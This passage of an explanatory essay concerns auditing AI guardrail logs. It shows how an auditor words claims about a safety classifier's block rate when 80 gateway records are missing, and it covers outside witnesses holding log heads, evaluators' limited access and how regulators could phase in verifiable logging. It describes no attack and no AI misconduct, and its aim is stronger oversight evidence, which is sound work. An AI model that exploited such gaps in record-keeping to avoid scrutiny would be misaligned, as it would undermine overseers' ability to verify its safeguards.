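The log with 80 missing records can support one claim without settling another. The first wording below is for a case where the auditor has also re-run the classifier and confirmed with the model's supplier that no blocked request reached the model.

Supported:

> "The guardrail blocked at least 90% of the harmful requests that passed through the gateway in March 2026. The log matches heads held by an outside witness. The log is missing 80 decisions, according to the gateway's count, but the conclusion holds whatever those decisions were."

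Supported on a stated assumption:

> "The guardrail blocked between 90% and 97.8% of these requests, if the model supplier's invoice is accurate. According to the invoice, none of the 80 missing requests was blocked. The auditors did not check the supplier's count."

Not determinable:

> "The evidence does not show whether the guardrail blocked at least 95% of these requests. The 80 missing decisions could put the rate on either side of 95%. The text of those requests could have resolved this, but the gateway has deleted it."

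The assumption in the second wording comes from a separate company with its own reasons to count correctly. An auditor could also get 97.8% by assuming that all 80 missing requests were harmless, but that is the point in doubt. Putting that assumption in a footnote would make the result look much stronger than it is.

If the operator had claimed a catch rate of 99%, the auditor could reject the claim outright, because even the upper limit is 98%.

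Zhao recommends naming the record that would have settled an undecided claim, and reporting a lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. The auditor can therefore criticise the operator for the 80 missing records without accusing it of deleting them. Sardianos and colleagues propose a stricter limit on accusations, under which a sealed and complete record from one witness supports only a description of its contents. Naming a responsible party also requires both evidence of causation and corroboration from independent witnesses in separate organisations.

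### Would most systems be impossible to assess?

Evaluators who insist on outside heads and independent counts may have to call many claims about current AI systems "not determinable". Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. However, they used language models to examine the frameworks, and the paper's human check did not cover this property. The finding also covers only what the frameworks provide, and an operator can add its own gateway or witness.

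Access is also a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. They depended on companies' goodwill for anything more.

A regulator may still have to decide whether a system can stay in use. If every system gets the same verdict, the regulator can't tell which operators are more careful, and those operators get no credit for the protections they have.

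This is a good argument against using a single pass mark, but it gives little reason to treat an unprotected log as verified. An evaluator can narrow the claim, as in the first sample wording, or state the assumption it depends on. They can also test the current guardrail with their own harmful requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a series of assurance levels for this kind of problem, and counts METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic among the first level 1 audits.

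An evaluator should accept less on trust when being wrong would do more harm. An operator's unverified count may be enough for a shopping assistant. If a system can delete a hospital's records, the regulator could reasonably make the operator bear the uncertainty by restricting the system until better evidence exists.

Strict demands are hardest to defend for past periods, because an operator that had no witness in March can't go back and add one in October. A regulator could announce in advance a date from which operators must send heads to an outsider, and accept conclusions with stated assumptions for earlier months. After that date, an operator would have little excuse for a missing head, since anchoring takes few resources.
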